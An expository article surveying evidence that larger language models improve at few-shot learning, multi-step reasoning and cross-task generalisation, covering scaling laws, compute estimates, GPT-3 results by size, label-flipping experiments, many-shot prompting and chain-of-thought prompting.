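# Evidence that large language models gain few-shot learning, multi-step reasoning and cross-task generalisation with scale

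## What is scaled, and what the three abilities are

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people then use it by giving it some text, called the prompt, which it continues. Since about 2020, developers have built larger models and trained them on more text, and researchers have reported that three abilities improved with this growth. Larger models pick up a task from fewer examples, solve problems that take more steps, and do better on kinds of task that nobody trained them to do. Researchers disagree about how general these gains are and what causes them, partly because "scale" covers several quantities and a good score on any of the three abilities can have more than one cause.

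### Next-token prediction and training compute

Models read and write text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the words "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, ideally with most of the probability on "Paris". During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in real text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network (also known as weights), to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text or mark out tasks in it. This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had no further training is called a base model.

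The penalty for one guess is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30 nats. The loss is the average penalty over many tokens, and lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats, the geometric average of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens is about one in seven. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, noted as a weakness that this measure weights every token equally, so a comma counts as much as the final digit of a sum.

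The scale of a training run has three parts: the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the arithmetic that the two together require. Kaplan and colleagues derived a simple rule for the third. One run through the network's layers, a forward pass, uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so it takes 2 operations per parameter for every token. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token, or

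$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $C$ the training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Two real models can be used to check the rule. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule. They aimed to match the training compute of an older model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. For Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), the rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eighth too low. The rule leaves out some arithmetic that depends on the length of the text being read, but it is good enough for comparing runs that differ by factors of ten.

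### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along a power law in each part of scale, provided that the other parts are not holding it back. For parameters the law is

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

with $N_c$ a constant that depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning. In a power law the same multiplication always buys the same proportional gain. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, which is 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two or from one billion to two. The exponent for training tokens is 0.095. For compute, spent in the best way, it is 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as diminishing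 returns. The returns are also very regular, which is why developers could plan around them.

This formula would let loss fall to zero, and it cannot, because nobody can predict real text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted more than 400 training runs with a formula that has a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the cost of having a network of limited size, and the third the cost of having trained it on limited data. Their published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper and fitted them again. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had made matters worse. Their corrected version is

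$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

Putting in Gopher's numbers gives a size term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.13, for a total of 2.00 nats. Chinchilla's numbers give 0.08 and 0.08, for a total of 1.97. Gopher was short of data, and a model a quarter of its size was predicted to do better on nearly the same compute. (The exponents look much larger than Kaplan's because they apply only to the part of the loss above the floor.)

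The two groups disagreed on how to use more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the earlier study's use of the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking training steps over time) for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues also supports increasing model size and tokens by the same factor, and puts the best ratio near 20 training tokens per parameter.

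That ratio matters for comparisons between models. In a size series, where researchers train models of several sizes in the same way on the same data, the ratio usually changes from model to model. Brown and colleagues trained all eight of their models on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest saw 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest fewer than two. Such a series isolates the effect of adding parameters, and the compute that comes with them, but does not measure the effect of adding data.

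*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that why loss follows a power law is an open question. The laws are patterns in measurements, and confidence in extending them depends on how long they have held.

### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

Everything above concerns pretraining. Since 2024 developers have also scaled two other things, and recent models mix all three.

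One is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used 16 attempts per problem and subtracted the group's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25 before any rescaling. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones.

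Progress here follows a different curve. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate $R$, the share of attempts that succeed, and fitted

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $C$ is now reinforcement learning compute, $R_0$ the starting pass rate, $A$ a ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the point at which half the gain has arrived, and $B$ the steepness. With $B = 1$, nine times $C_{\text{mid}}$ delivers 90% of the possible gain. The ceiling differs between training recipes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most runs stop long before the plateau, where a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits about as well. Both formulas predicted mathematics results reliably at up to twice the compute used for fitting, and coding and planning less so. Khatri and colleagues also fitted their curve to problems set aside from the same collection as the training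 problems, so the curve describes improvement at the trained kind of task. Whether the improvement reaches other kinds is a separate matter.

Developers publish little, so it is hard to establish how large this stage is relative to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How far can reasoning models scale*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates about 20% for its sibling R1 and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both sources report a roughly tenfold increase between OpenAI's models o1 and o3. The boundary between the stages is also not fixed. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to ordinary pretraining text, rewarding the model for predicting the next segment.

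The other new quantity is computation at answer time, which changes no weights. A model can write a long chain of thought (intermediate steps before its answer), or it can produce many answers from which a vote or a scoring program picks one. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a model of Chinchilla's size that writes 10,000 tokens of steps uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 64 such attempts use about 9 × 10¹⁶. This computation affects the choice of model size, since a smaller model uses less of it per token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that once developers count it, the best use of compute is to train a small model well past 20 tokens per parameter.

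OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more time spent on each answer. The model also had three different scores on the same exam, depending on whether OpenAI took one answer, the majority of 64, or the best of 1,000 according to a learned scorer. A gap between o1 and an earlier model is therefore poor evidence about the effect of model size. Researchers can still separate these factors, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does by training small chess models of four sizes with different splits of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

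### Few-shot learning, multi-step reasoning and cross-task generalisation

The simplest way to tell the three abilities apart is to give a model the same small problem in several forms. Adding "let's think step by step", which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* uses as the motto of the chain-of-thought approach, is enough to turn the plain problem into a prompt for multi-step reasoning.

| Form | Prompt |
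|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Give the number left. 3 boxes of 12 pencils, 7 removed → |
| Few-shot | Give the number left. 2 bags of 10 apples, 4 removed → 16. 5 trays of 6 eggs, 9 removed → 21. 3 boxes of 12 pencils, 7 removed → |
| Chain of thought, zero-shot | Give the number left. 3 boxes of 12 pencils, 7 removed. Let's think step by step. |
| Chain of thought, few-shot | Give the number left. 2 bags of 10 apples, 4 removed: 2 × 10 = 20, 20 − 4 = 16 → 16. 3 boxes of 12 pencils, 7 removed: |

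*Few-shot learning* is doing a task better because of a handful of examples in the prompt, up to about a hundred. It is one form of in-context learning, which covers any improvement that comes from examples or instructions in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Brown and colleagues contrast it with fine-tuning, which changes the weights and typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The gain over the zero-shot score, which is measured without examples, is more informative than the few-shot score alone, because a model with a high few-shot score may have been able to do the task anyway. "Learning from less data" is ambiguous, since the data may be examples in the prompt, examples in fine-tuning, or pretraining tokens. GPT-3, for instance, could use a few dozen examples in a prompt, but it had already read far more text in pretraining than a person reads in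 a lifetime.

*Multi-step reasoning* is solving a problem in which the result of one step is needed for the next, as 36 is in the pencil problem. In the first two forms, the model must answer immediately, using only the computation that fits into one or two forward passes. With a chain of thought, it writes "36" into the text and uses it in the next step. Researchers testing reasoning therefore have to specify whether the model may write steps, and how many.

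*Cross-task generalisation* is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on others. To measure it, researchers train a model on many tasks, leave out some kinds, and compare its scores on the held-out kinds before and after training. The training may be reinforcement learning or instruction tuning, in which the model learns from many tasks phrased as instructions with correct responses. The held-out tasks are excluded only from this stage of training and may well have appeared in the pretraining text.

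### Three readings of a good score

Suppose a model correctly answers the pencil problem with 29. It may be reproducing the answer from its training data, which is recall. The problem may not have been in that data, but the model may have learned multiplication, subtraction and how such puzzles describe them, and combined these, which is recombination. Or it may have learned something new from the prompt.

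The plain pencil problem can hardly show the third, because arithmetic is so common in the training data, but a changed version can. If every example gives its answer with the digits reversed, 61 for 16 and 12 for 21, a model that then writes 92 has taken the rule from the examples. However, the model may already have been able to reverse digits, in which case the examples merely selected that skill. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new skills from examples or selects ones it already has. They described a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a skill from nothing, and suggested that translation must be learned in pretraining, while using an invented word after one definition probably is not. Examples can also help by showing the format of the answer. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, they let the model infer that the answer should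 be exactly one word.

The readings lead to different expectations about new problems. Recall fails once the numbers change. Recombination should carry over to new arrangements of familiar parts and break down where a part is missing, and only learning from the prompt would help with a rule that has no precedent in training. One model may do all three on different questions in the same test, so an average score cannot settle the matter. The main kinds of evidence differ in what they can separate:

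| Evidence | What researchers control | What it can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Models of different sizes | Size, with data and method constant | Ties a change in score to size; does not separate the readings |
| Theory | The design of an idealised network | What a network could compute with or without written steps, whatever trained models do |
| Training on constructed data | Every training example | All three readings, though usually in small models and artificial tasks |
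| Transfer experiments | The tasks in one stage of training | Whether that training caused a gain elsewhere; pretraining may still have covered the held-out task |
| Tests against memorisation | The wording, date or novelty of the questions | Recall from the other two |
| Statistics over released models | Only the choice of models and tests | Whether scores rise together; not why |

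## Few-shot learning and sample efficiency in models of different sizes

### GPT-3 at eight sizes

The best-known evidence that larger models benefit more from examples comes from the paper that introduced GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trained eight models with the same design and 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and called only the largest one GPT-3.

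The researchers gave every model the same tests zero-shot, one-shot (with one worked example) and few-shot. In the few-shot condition, they included as many examples as would fit in the models' 2,048-token context window, usually 10 to 100. For most tests, they drew these examples at random from the task's training set for each question.

Across 42 tests scored by accuracy, the zero-shot average rose steadily with model size and the few-shot average rose faster. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models are therefore better at learning from a prompt, but warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. Results vary widely between tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, zero-shot first and few-shot second, for four of the eight model sizes.

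| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4.2 → 7.0 | 19.7 → 32.1 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 1.8 → 5.5 | 4.6 → 19.6 | 8.2 → 33.5 | 14.4 → 41.5 |
| Two-digit addition | 0.7 → 2.0 | 0.9 → 4.5 | 15.4 → 55.5 | 76.9 → 100 |
| Cycled letters | 0.6 → 4.6 | 0.0 → 14.5 | 2.6 → 27.7 | 3.7 → 37.9 |
| SAT analogies | 35.6 → 30.5 | 44.1 → 40.6 | 52.7 → 53.5 | 53.7 → 65.2 |
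| LAMBADA | 42.7 → 22.0 | 63.6 → 57.0 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 76.2 → 86.4 |

TriviaQA and WebQuestions are sets of general-knowledge questions, which the models answered without any text to consult. On WebQuestions, the gap between scores with and without examples grows with each of the seven increases in model size, from 4 points to 27. On TriviaQA, it reaches 16 points at 13 billion parameters and then falls to 7 at 175 billion. A high score without examples explains only part of that fall, because the examples also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors, 19% at 175 billion parameters compared with 27% at 13 billion. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike what GPT-3 had read. If so, the examples there mostly showed the model what form an answer should take, and a large gap partly reflects how unusual the test is.

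For arithmetic, the researchers generated 2,000 random problems of each type and accepted only exact answers. With examples, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right. With three digits, it scored 80.2% on addition and 94.2% on subtraction. Its scores on both operations fell to about 25% with four digits and 9 to 10% with five. It solved 29.2% of two-digit multiplications and 21.3% of problems like 9 × (7 + 5). The 13-billion-parameter model got about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions right and under 10% of everything else. GPT-3 was probably calculating its answers, since few of the three-digit problems turned up in a search of the training text and its mistakes included failing to carry a 1. Most of the difference between the two largest models was present without examples. GPT-3 scored 76.9% on two-digit addition with no examples, while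 the smaller model scored 55.5% with fifty.

The letter puzzles are a cleaner test of learning from a prompt, because GPT-3 could hardly do them without examples. Brown and colleagues made five kinds of puzzle from 10,000 common words and put 100 examples in the few-shot prompt. In one kind, they moved letters from one end of the word to the other, so the model had to turn "lyinevitab" back into "inevitably". In another, they put a random punctuation mark or space between every two letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

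| Puzzle (GPT-3, 175 billion) | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted marks | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Cycled letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, two letters fixed at each end | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Anagram, one letter fixed at each end | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With 100 examples, the smallest model removed the inserted marks correctly 0.1% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 11.0%, the 13-billion-parameter model 27.3% and GPT-3 67.2%. When Brown and colleagues increased the number of examples, accuracy rose more steeply in larger models.

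"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" concluded that GPT-3 learns these puzzles from the prompt, since it fails without examples and such puzzles should be rare in ordinary text, although the paper could not confirm that they were absent from the training data. The one-shot results make this conclusion less certain. A single example raised the score on inserted marks from 8% to 45%, probably by clarifying the instruction, since it is hard to see how one example could teach the whole skill. The further rise to 67% with more examples is better evidence of learning, though some of it may also come from the model identifying the right task more reliably.

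Models of every size failed to spell words backwards, a task most people would find easier than solving an anagram. GPT-3 did no better with 100 examples than with one. Models process fragments of words rather than letters, which makes all five puzzles harder than they look, but that does not explain why performance improved on the other four and not on this one.

GPT-3 was also weak at comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4% with examples, about the same as guessing (50%). ANLI asks whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and its makers chose questions that earlier systems got wrong. The seven smaller models scored no better than guessing (one in three), even with examples. GPT-3 reached about 40% on the last and hardest round, compared with 48.3% for the best model that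 had trained on the task. Brown and colleagues thought this might be because their models read strictly from left to right, which makes it hard to go back and compare.

In SAT analogy questions, from the American college entrance exam, the test-taker picks which of five word pairs has the same relation as a given pair. The largest GPT-3 model scored 65.2% with examples in its prompt, 11.5 points higher than without them. The average college applicant scored 57%. In smaller models, the examples made little difference or lowered the score. With only 374 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so most of the differences at smaller sizes could be noise, but the largest model's gain is too big to be explained that way.

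The few-shot gap is a rough measure for two further reasons. On LAMBADA, where adding examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 21 points and raised GPT-3's by 10, the zero-shot and few-shot prompts also had different layouts. And where a task had separate development data, the researchers used it to choose how many examples to include, an advantage the zero-shot condition could not have.

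### What the examples contribute

A model's few-shot score rises whether it learns a rule from the examples or only uses them to identify a familiar task. Researchers have tried to separate these two effects by altering the answers in the examples.

Two hypothetical models at opposite extremes could each correctly mark 90% of film reviews as positive or negative when given ordinary examples. One uses the examples only to recognise the task and then relies on what it learned in pretraining, while the other ignores pretraining and copies whatever rule the examples follow. Their scores against the true answers would differ as follows.

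| Labels in the examples | Model that only recognises the task | Model that only learns the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 90% |
| Random | 90% | 50% |
| Flipped ("positive" for bad reviews) | 90% | 10% |
| Meaningless ("foo" and "bar") | 50% | 90% |

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) found that replacing the correct labels in few-shot examples with random ones reduced accuracy only slightly. This suggests that few-shot prompting mostly draws on abilities a model already has, and that the examples help by showing the format and the kind of input.

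In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) compared how models of different sizes respond to examples with flipped or meaningless labels, using seven classification tasks with 16 examples per class and 100 test questions per task. As the researchers flipped more of the labels, small models hardly changed their answers, while large models changed theirs a great deal. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. If it had reversed all its original answers, its accuracy would have been 9.7%, so it behaved as if it followed the flipped examples on about five questions in six.

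Results were similar with meaningless labels. Replacing "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar" hurt small models much more than large ones, and additional examples helped large models more. The clearest comparison uses PaLM, a Google model that came in three sizes with the same training data and procedure. On RTE, which is like ANLI but with two possible answers, the versions with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters scored at about chance, and the 540 billion version scored well above it. On a test of recognising hate speech, accuracy jumped between 8 billion and 62 billion. Each task had only 100 questions, so a model that guesses at random will quite often score anywhere from 40% to 60%. These results can therefore show a large jump but would miss a modest improvement before it.

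Model size only partly explains these results. When all labels were flipped, the accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters fell to the level of guessing, whereas a model that followed the examples would have fallen below it. Wei and colleagues therefore grouped it with the "small" models, which is circular if the claim is that large models follow flipped labels. The model that followed them best, text-davinci-002, had received additional training, and OpenAI had not published its size. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than the base model at using "foo" and "bar" as labels. Its 8-billion-parameter version gained 9.6 points and almost matched the 62-billion-parameter base model. Yet Flan-PaLM was worse at following flipped labels. With every label flipped, accuracy fell as low as 31% in the base models but never below the guessing rate in any Flan-PaLM model.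 Instruction tuning apparently improved the ability to learn a rule but also strengthened the tendency to read "positive" as positive, and this tendency prevailed when the two conflicted.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separately measured the two uses of examples, which they called task recognition and task learning. They found that task recognition is already present in small models and improves little with model size or more examples, while task learning appears in larger models and keeps improving with more examples.

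Most of these results are consistent with each other. Random labels barely reduce accuracy when the labels have familiar names and the model relies on recognizing the task, as is the case for most small models on most standard tests. Larger base models can either recognize the task or learn the rule from the prompt, depending on the examples. With ordinary labels the two approaches don't conflict, but with consistently flipped or meaningless labels only the rule in the prompt helps. It is still unclear why 175 billion parameters were not enough for GPT-3 to do the same. All of this evidence also comes from sorting short texts into a few classes. A model that learns to answer "foo" to bad reviews has learned a new name for a distinction it could already make, which is much less than learning a new skill.

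### Hundreds of examples in the prompt

GPT-3's prompt could hold at most about a hundred examples. Later models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and researchers began to ask whether accuracy keeps improving with hundreds or thousands of examples. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) reported in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that it often does. They found gains over few-shot prompting on a wide range of tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, although those gains tended to shrink as the prompt grew.

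Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*. They put increasing numbers of solved mathematics problems into the prompts of four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini) and ran each test 20 times. Accuracy rose, peaked and then fell in all four. They then tested up to 1,300 examples on versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had built to read a million tokens, and accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples. The 14-billion-parameter version held up better than the 7-billion one, but its accuracy also dropped.

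It is perhaps not very surprising that performance on mathematics falls as examples are added. Once a model has picked up the format, another solved problem adds little that helps with the next, and a longer prompt can itself hurt performance. A fairer test of many-shot learning would use a task where the examples contain all the useful information.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *MachineLearningLM*. They took tables of data from fields such as finance, biology and healthcare, where the task is to predict a category from a row of values, and removed the column names. Without the names, a model cannot use what it knows about, say, income and loan defaults, and has to find the pattern in the rows. They compared language models with random forests, a standard statistical method that averages many decision trees and is trained from scratch on each table. The figures are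 average accuracy in per cent.

| Examples | GPT-5-mini | o3-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | The same Qwen model after special training | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.8 | 57.0 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| 16 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 53.9 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| 64 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 57.2 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| 128 | 61.0 | 58.4 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 74.3 |
| 512 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 77.7 |

With eight examples, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o3-mini were nearly as accurate as the random forest, but they improved much less with more examples. Between 8 and 512 examples, the random forest gained 18.6 points and GPT-5-mini gained 4.7, while o3-mini peaked at 64 examples and ended 1.8 points above its starting score. The random forest was already more accurate with 16 examples than GPT-5-mini was with 512.

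The fifth column suggests why. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B further training on about three million artificial prediction tasks, each generated from a random network of causes and effects and presented with up to 1,024 examples. During a warm-up stage they kept only those test rows that a random forest had predicted correctly. Afterwards the model came within about 2.5 points of the random forest at every number of examples, on real tables it had not trained on. A 7-billion-parameter network can therefore make good use of hundreds of examples. Ordinary training had not taught it to, and had apparently not taught GPT-5-mini or o3-mini either. (How a network might carry out such learning inside a single prompt is a question for theory and for experiments on constructed data.)

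How well a model uses eight examples therefore predicts little about how well it uses 500. The positive and negative results also come from different models and tasks. Nobody has published a comparison as controlled as the GPT-3 series that tests models of many sizes, all trained the same way, on prompts of up to a thousand examples. The Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters come closest, but two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

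Extra context can also make small models perform worse. Hu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 models of four sizes play text versions of board and card games against the 32-billion-parameter model, with or without records of up to three earlier games in the prompt. The records generally harmed the 1.5-billion model, whose win rate fell from 0.30 to 0.11 in checkers and from 0.45 to 0.20 in Stratego. The 32-billion model improved from 0.6 to 0.8 in Stratego and from 0.6 to 0.9 in a bluffing game. Each rate is based on 20 matches, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is only four more wins, and no single comparison is strong evidence. However, the direction of the effect at each size was fairly consistent across games, and a written description of the rules and strategy also harmed the 1.5-billion model and mostly helped the 14-billion and 32-billion models.

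On logic puzzles, by contrast, written hints helped the smaller model more. On one set, they raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.36 to 0.42 and the 72-billion-parameter model's from 0.54 to 0.57. The smaller model had more to gain because the larger one could already work out what the hints said. Larger models seem to benefit more from context when the difficulty lies in using the information rather than in lacking it.

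### Three measures of sample efficiency

The evidence that larger models learn from less data is different for pretraining tokens, fine-tuning examples and examples in the prompt.

For pretraining tokens, the corrected loss formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives an estimate. Suppose the target is a loss of 2.10 nats. Setting $L = 2.10$ and solving for the number of tokens gives

$$D = \left(\frac{2085}{2.10 - 1.817 - 482/N^{0.348}}\right)^{1/0.366}.$$

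To reach the target loss, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 590 billion tokens, and one with 70 billion parameters would need about 93 billion, roughly a sixth as many. By the $6ND$ rule, the larger model would still use about 1.6 times as much computation. A model with 1 billion parameters could not reach the target with any amount of data, because its size term alone is 0.36 and the target is only 0.28 above the floor. Even if the size term were zero, a model would need about 37 billion tokens according to the formula.

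Fine-tuning examples come next. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models of many sizes on English text and then fine-tuned them on computer code in the language Python. They asked how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without any pretraining. This quantity, the effective data transferred, followed

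$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\,0.18}\,N^{\,0.38},$$

where $D_F$ is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, $N$ the number of parameters and $k$ a constant that depends on the two kinds of data. Ten times the Python multiplies $D_T$ by 1.5, and ten times the parameters multiplies it by 2.4. Making the model ten times larger therefore has about the same effect on $D_T$ as collecting a hundred times more Python. The formula applies where fine-tuning data are scarce, and it describes loss on one kind of text, so it does not say how many examples a model needs to learn a particular task.

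Prompting can appear to need far fewer examples than fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older and much smaller Google model, on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks. BERT-Large had been fine-tuned on 125,000 SuperGLUE examples, but GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat it. They also tested a version of BERT-Large that had trained on 630,000 examples in all. It outperformed the ordinary version by about as much as GPT-3 with eight examples outperformed GPT-3 with one.

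That comparison makes prompting look more sample-efficient than it is, since GPT-3 had done most of its learning before it saw the first example. The best fine-tuned model at the time scored 89.0 on SuperGLUE, while GPT-3 with 32 examples per task scored 71.8. Hu and colleagues found the same trade-off within one experiment on mathematics. Three examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but only fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

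The comparison with people also depends on whether one counts the examples in the prompt or the text used in pretraining. Brown and colleagues thought the zero-shot and one-shot conditions were the fairest match to how people receive instructions, and with one example GPT-3 scored 59.1% on the SAT analogies, slightly above the average applicant. But GPT-3 was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words at the 0.7 words per token that Brown and colleagues report. A child who heard speech at 150 words a minute for twelve hours every day would hear about 390 million words by the age of ten, far more than any real child hears. GPT-3 was trained on more than 500 times that number.

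Increasing model size alone would not close this gap, if the loss formula holds so far outside the range of real models. Even an infinitely large model would need 37 billion tokens, or about 26 billion words, which is more than 60 times the imaginary child's total. The comparison is rough, because a loss of 2.10 nats on web text does not measure what a ten-year-old can do with language, and a ten-year-old could not answer most of TriviaQA. Children also see and handle the things that people talk about, and Brown and colleagues suggested that such information might reduce how much text a model needs.

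### How far the size comparisons go

The eight GPT-3 models differed only in parameter count, and so in training compute, apart from the usual adjustments to learning rate and batch size. Comparing them therefore provides very direct evidence that larger models do better with a few examples.

The spacing of the sizes is a bigger problem. Each of the first seven models is about two to three times the size of the one before, but GPT-3 is more than 13 times the size of the seventh. Several of the most striking results appear only in that last step, namely the benefit of examples on SAT analogies, the first progress on ANLI and reliable three-digit arithmetic. These results all depend on one model from one training run. Across such a wide gap, gradual improvement would look like a sudden jump, and the series has no model of intermediate size to show which occurred.

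Developers have since trained many small models on much more text than the GPT-3 models were trained on. In *Small Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters and found that developers often train them on far more tokens per parameter than the recommended Chinchilla ratio. Models of similar size and design also performed differently, depending on their training data and settings.

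Changes in training can matter more than size. Hu and colleagues designed eight games to test learning from advice, rules and past play. On these games, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models won 34% of matches at 7 billion parameters, 47% at 14 billion and 51% at 32 billion. Qwen3, the next generation, won 49% at 8 billion and 60% at 14 billion, so its 14-billion model outperformed a Qwen2.5 model more than twice its size.

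## Reasoning with and without written steps in models of different sizes

Answering immediately, without writing out steps, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly but solved only about a fifth of problems like 9 × (7 + 5), where the second step depends on the result of the first. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that large models get far more multi-step problems right if they write out the steps first. Scores with and without written steps also change differently as models grow.

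### Chain-of-thought prompting in three model families

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models with eight solved word problems followed by a new one. Each example had a question and its answer, and in the chain-of-thought condition it also included a few sentences of working. The researchers wrote the working themselves and used the same eight examples for four of their five sets of mathematics problems.

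The tests covered three families of models: Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two of the test sets, first for direct answers and then for answers with written steps. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that usually take several steps, and MultiArith contains easier problems.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | MultiArith |
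|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 → 0.4 | 5.8 → 1.5 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 → 1.9 | 5.8 → 1.8 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 → 1.6 | 5.2 → 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 → 8.2 | 8.7 → 32.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 → 14.3 | 7.6 → 44.9 |
| InstructGPT | 350 million | 2.2 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.8 |
| InstructGPT | 1.3 billion | 2.4 → 0.5 | 2.2 → 0.5 |
| InstructGPT | 6.7 billion | 4.0 → 2.4 | 4.5 → 2.8 |
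| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 15.6 → 46.9 | 33.8 → 91.7 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 → 4.1 | 4.2 → 15.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 → 29.9 | 7.3 → 73.7 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 → 56.9 | 42.2 → 94.7 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that written steps only help in models with around 100 billion parameters, but their results suggest a lower threshold. Steps tripled the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model's score on GSM8K and nearly quadrupled the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model's score on MultiArith. On both tests, steps lowered the scores of the LaMDA and InstructGPT models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The threshold evidently depends on the problems and the model family, and it is hard to locate because neither PaLM nor LaMDA had a model between 8 and 62 billion parameters.

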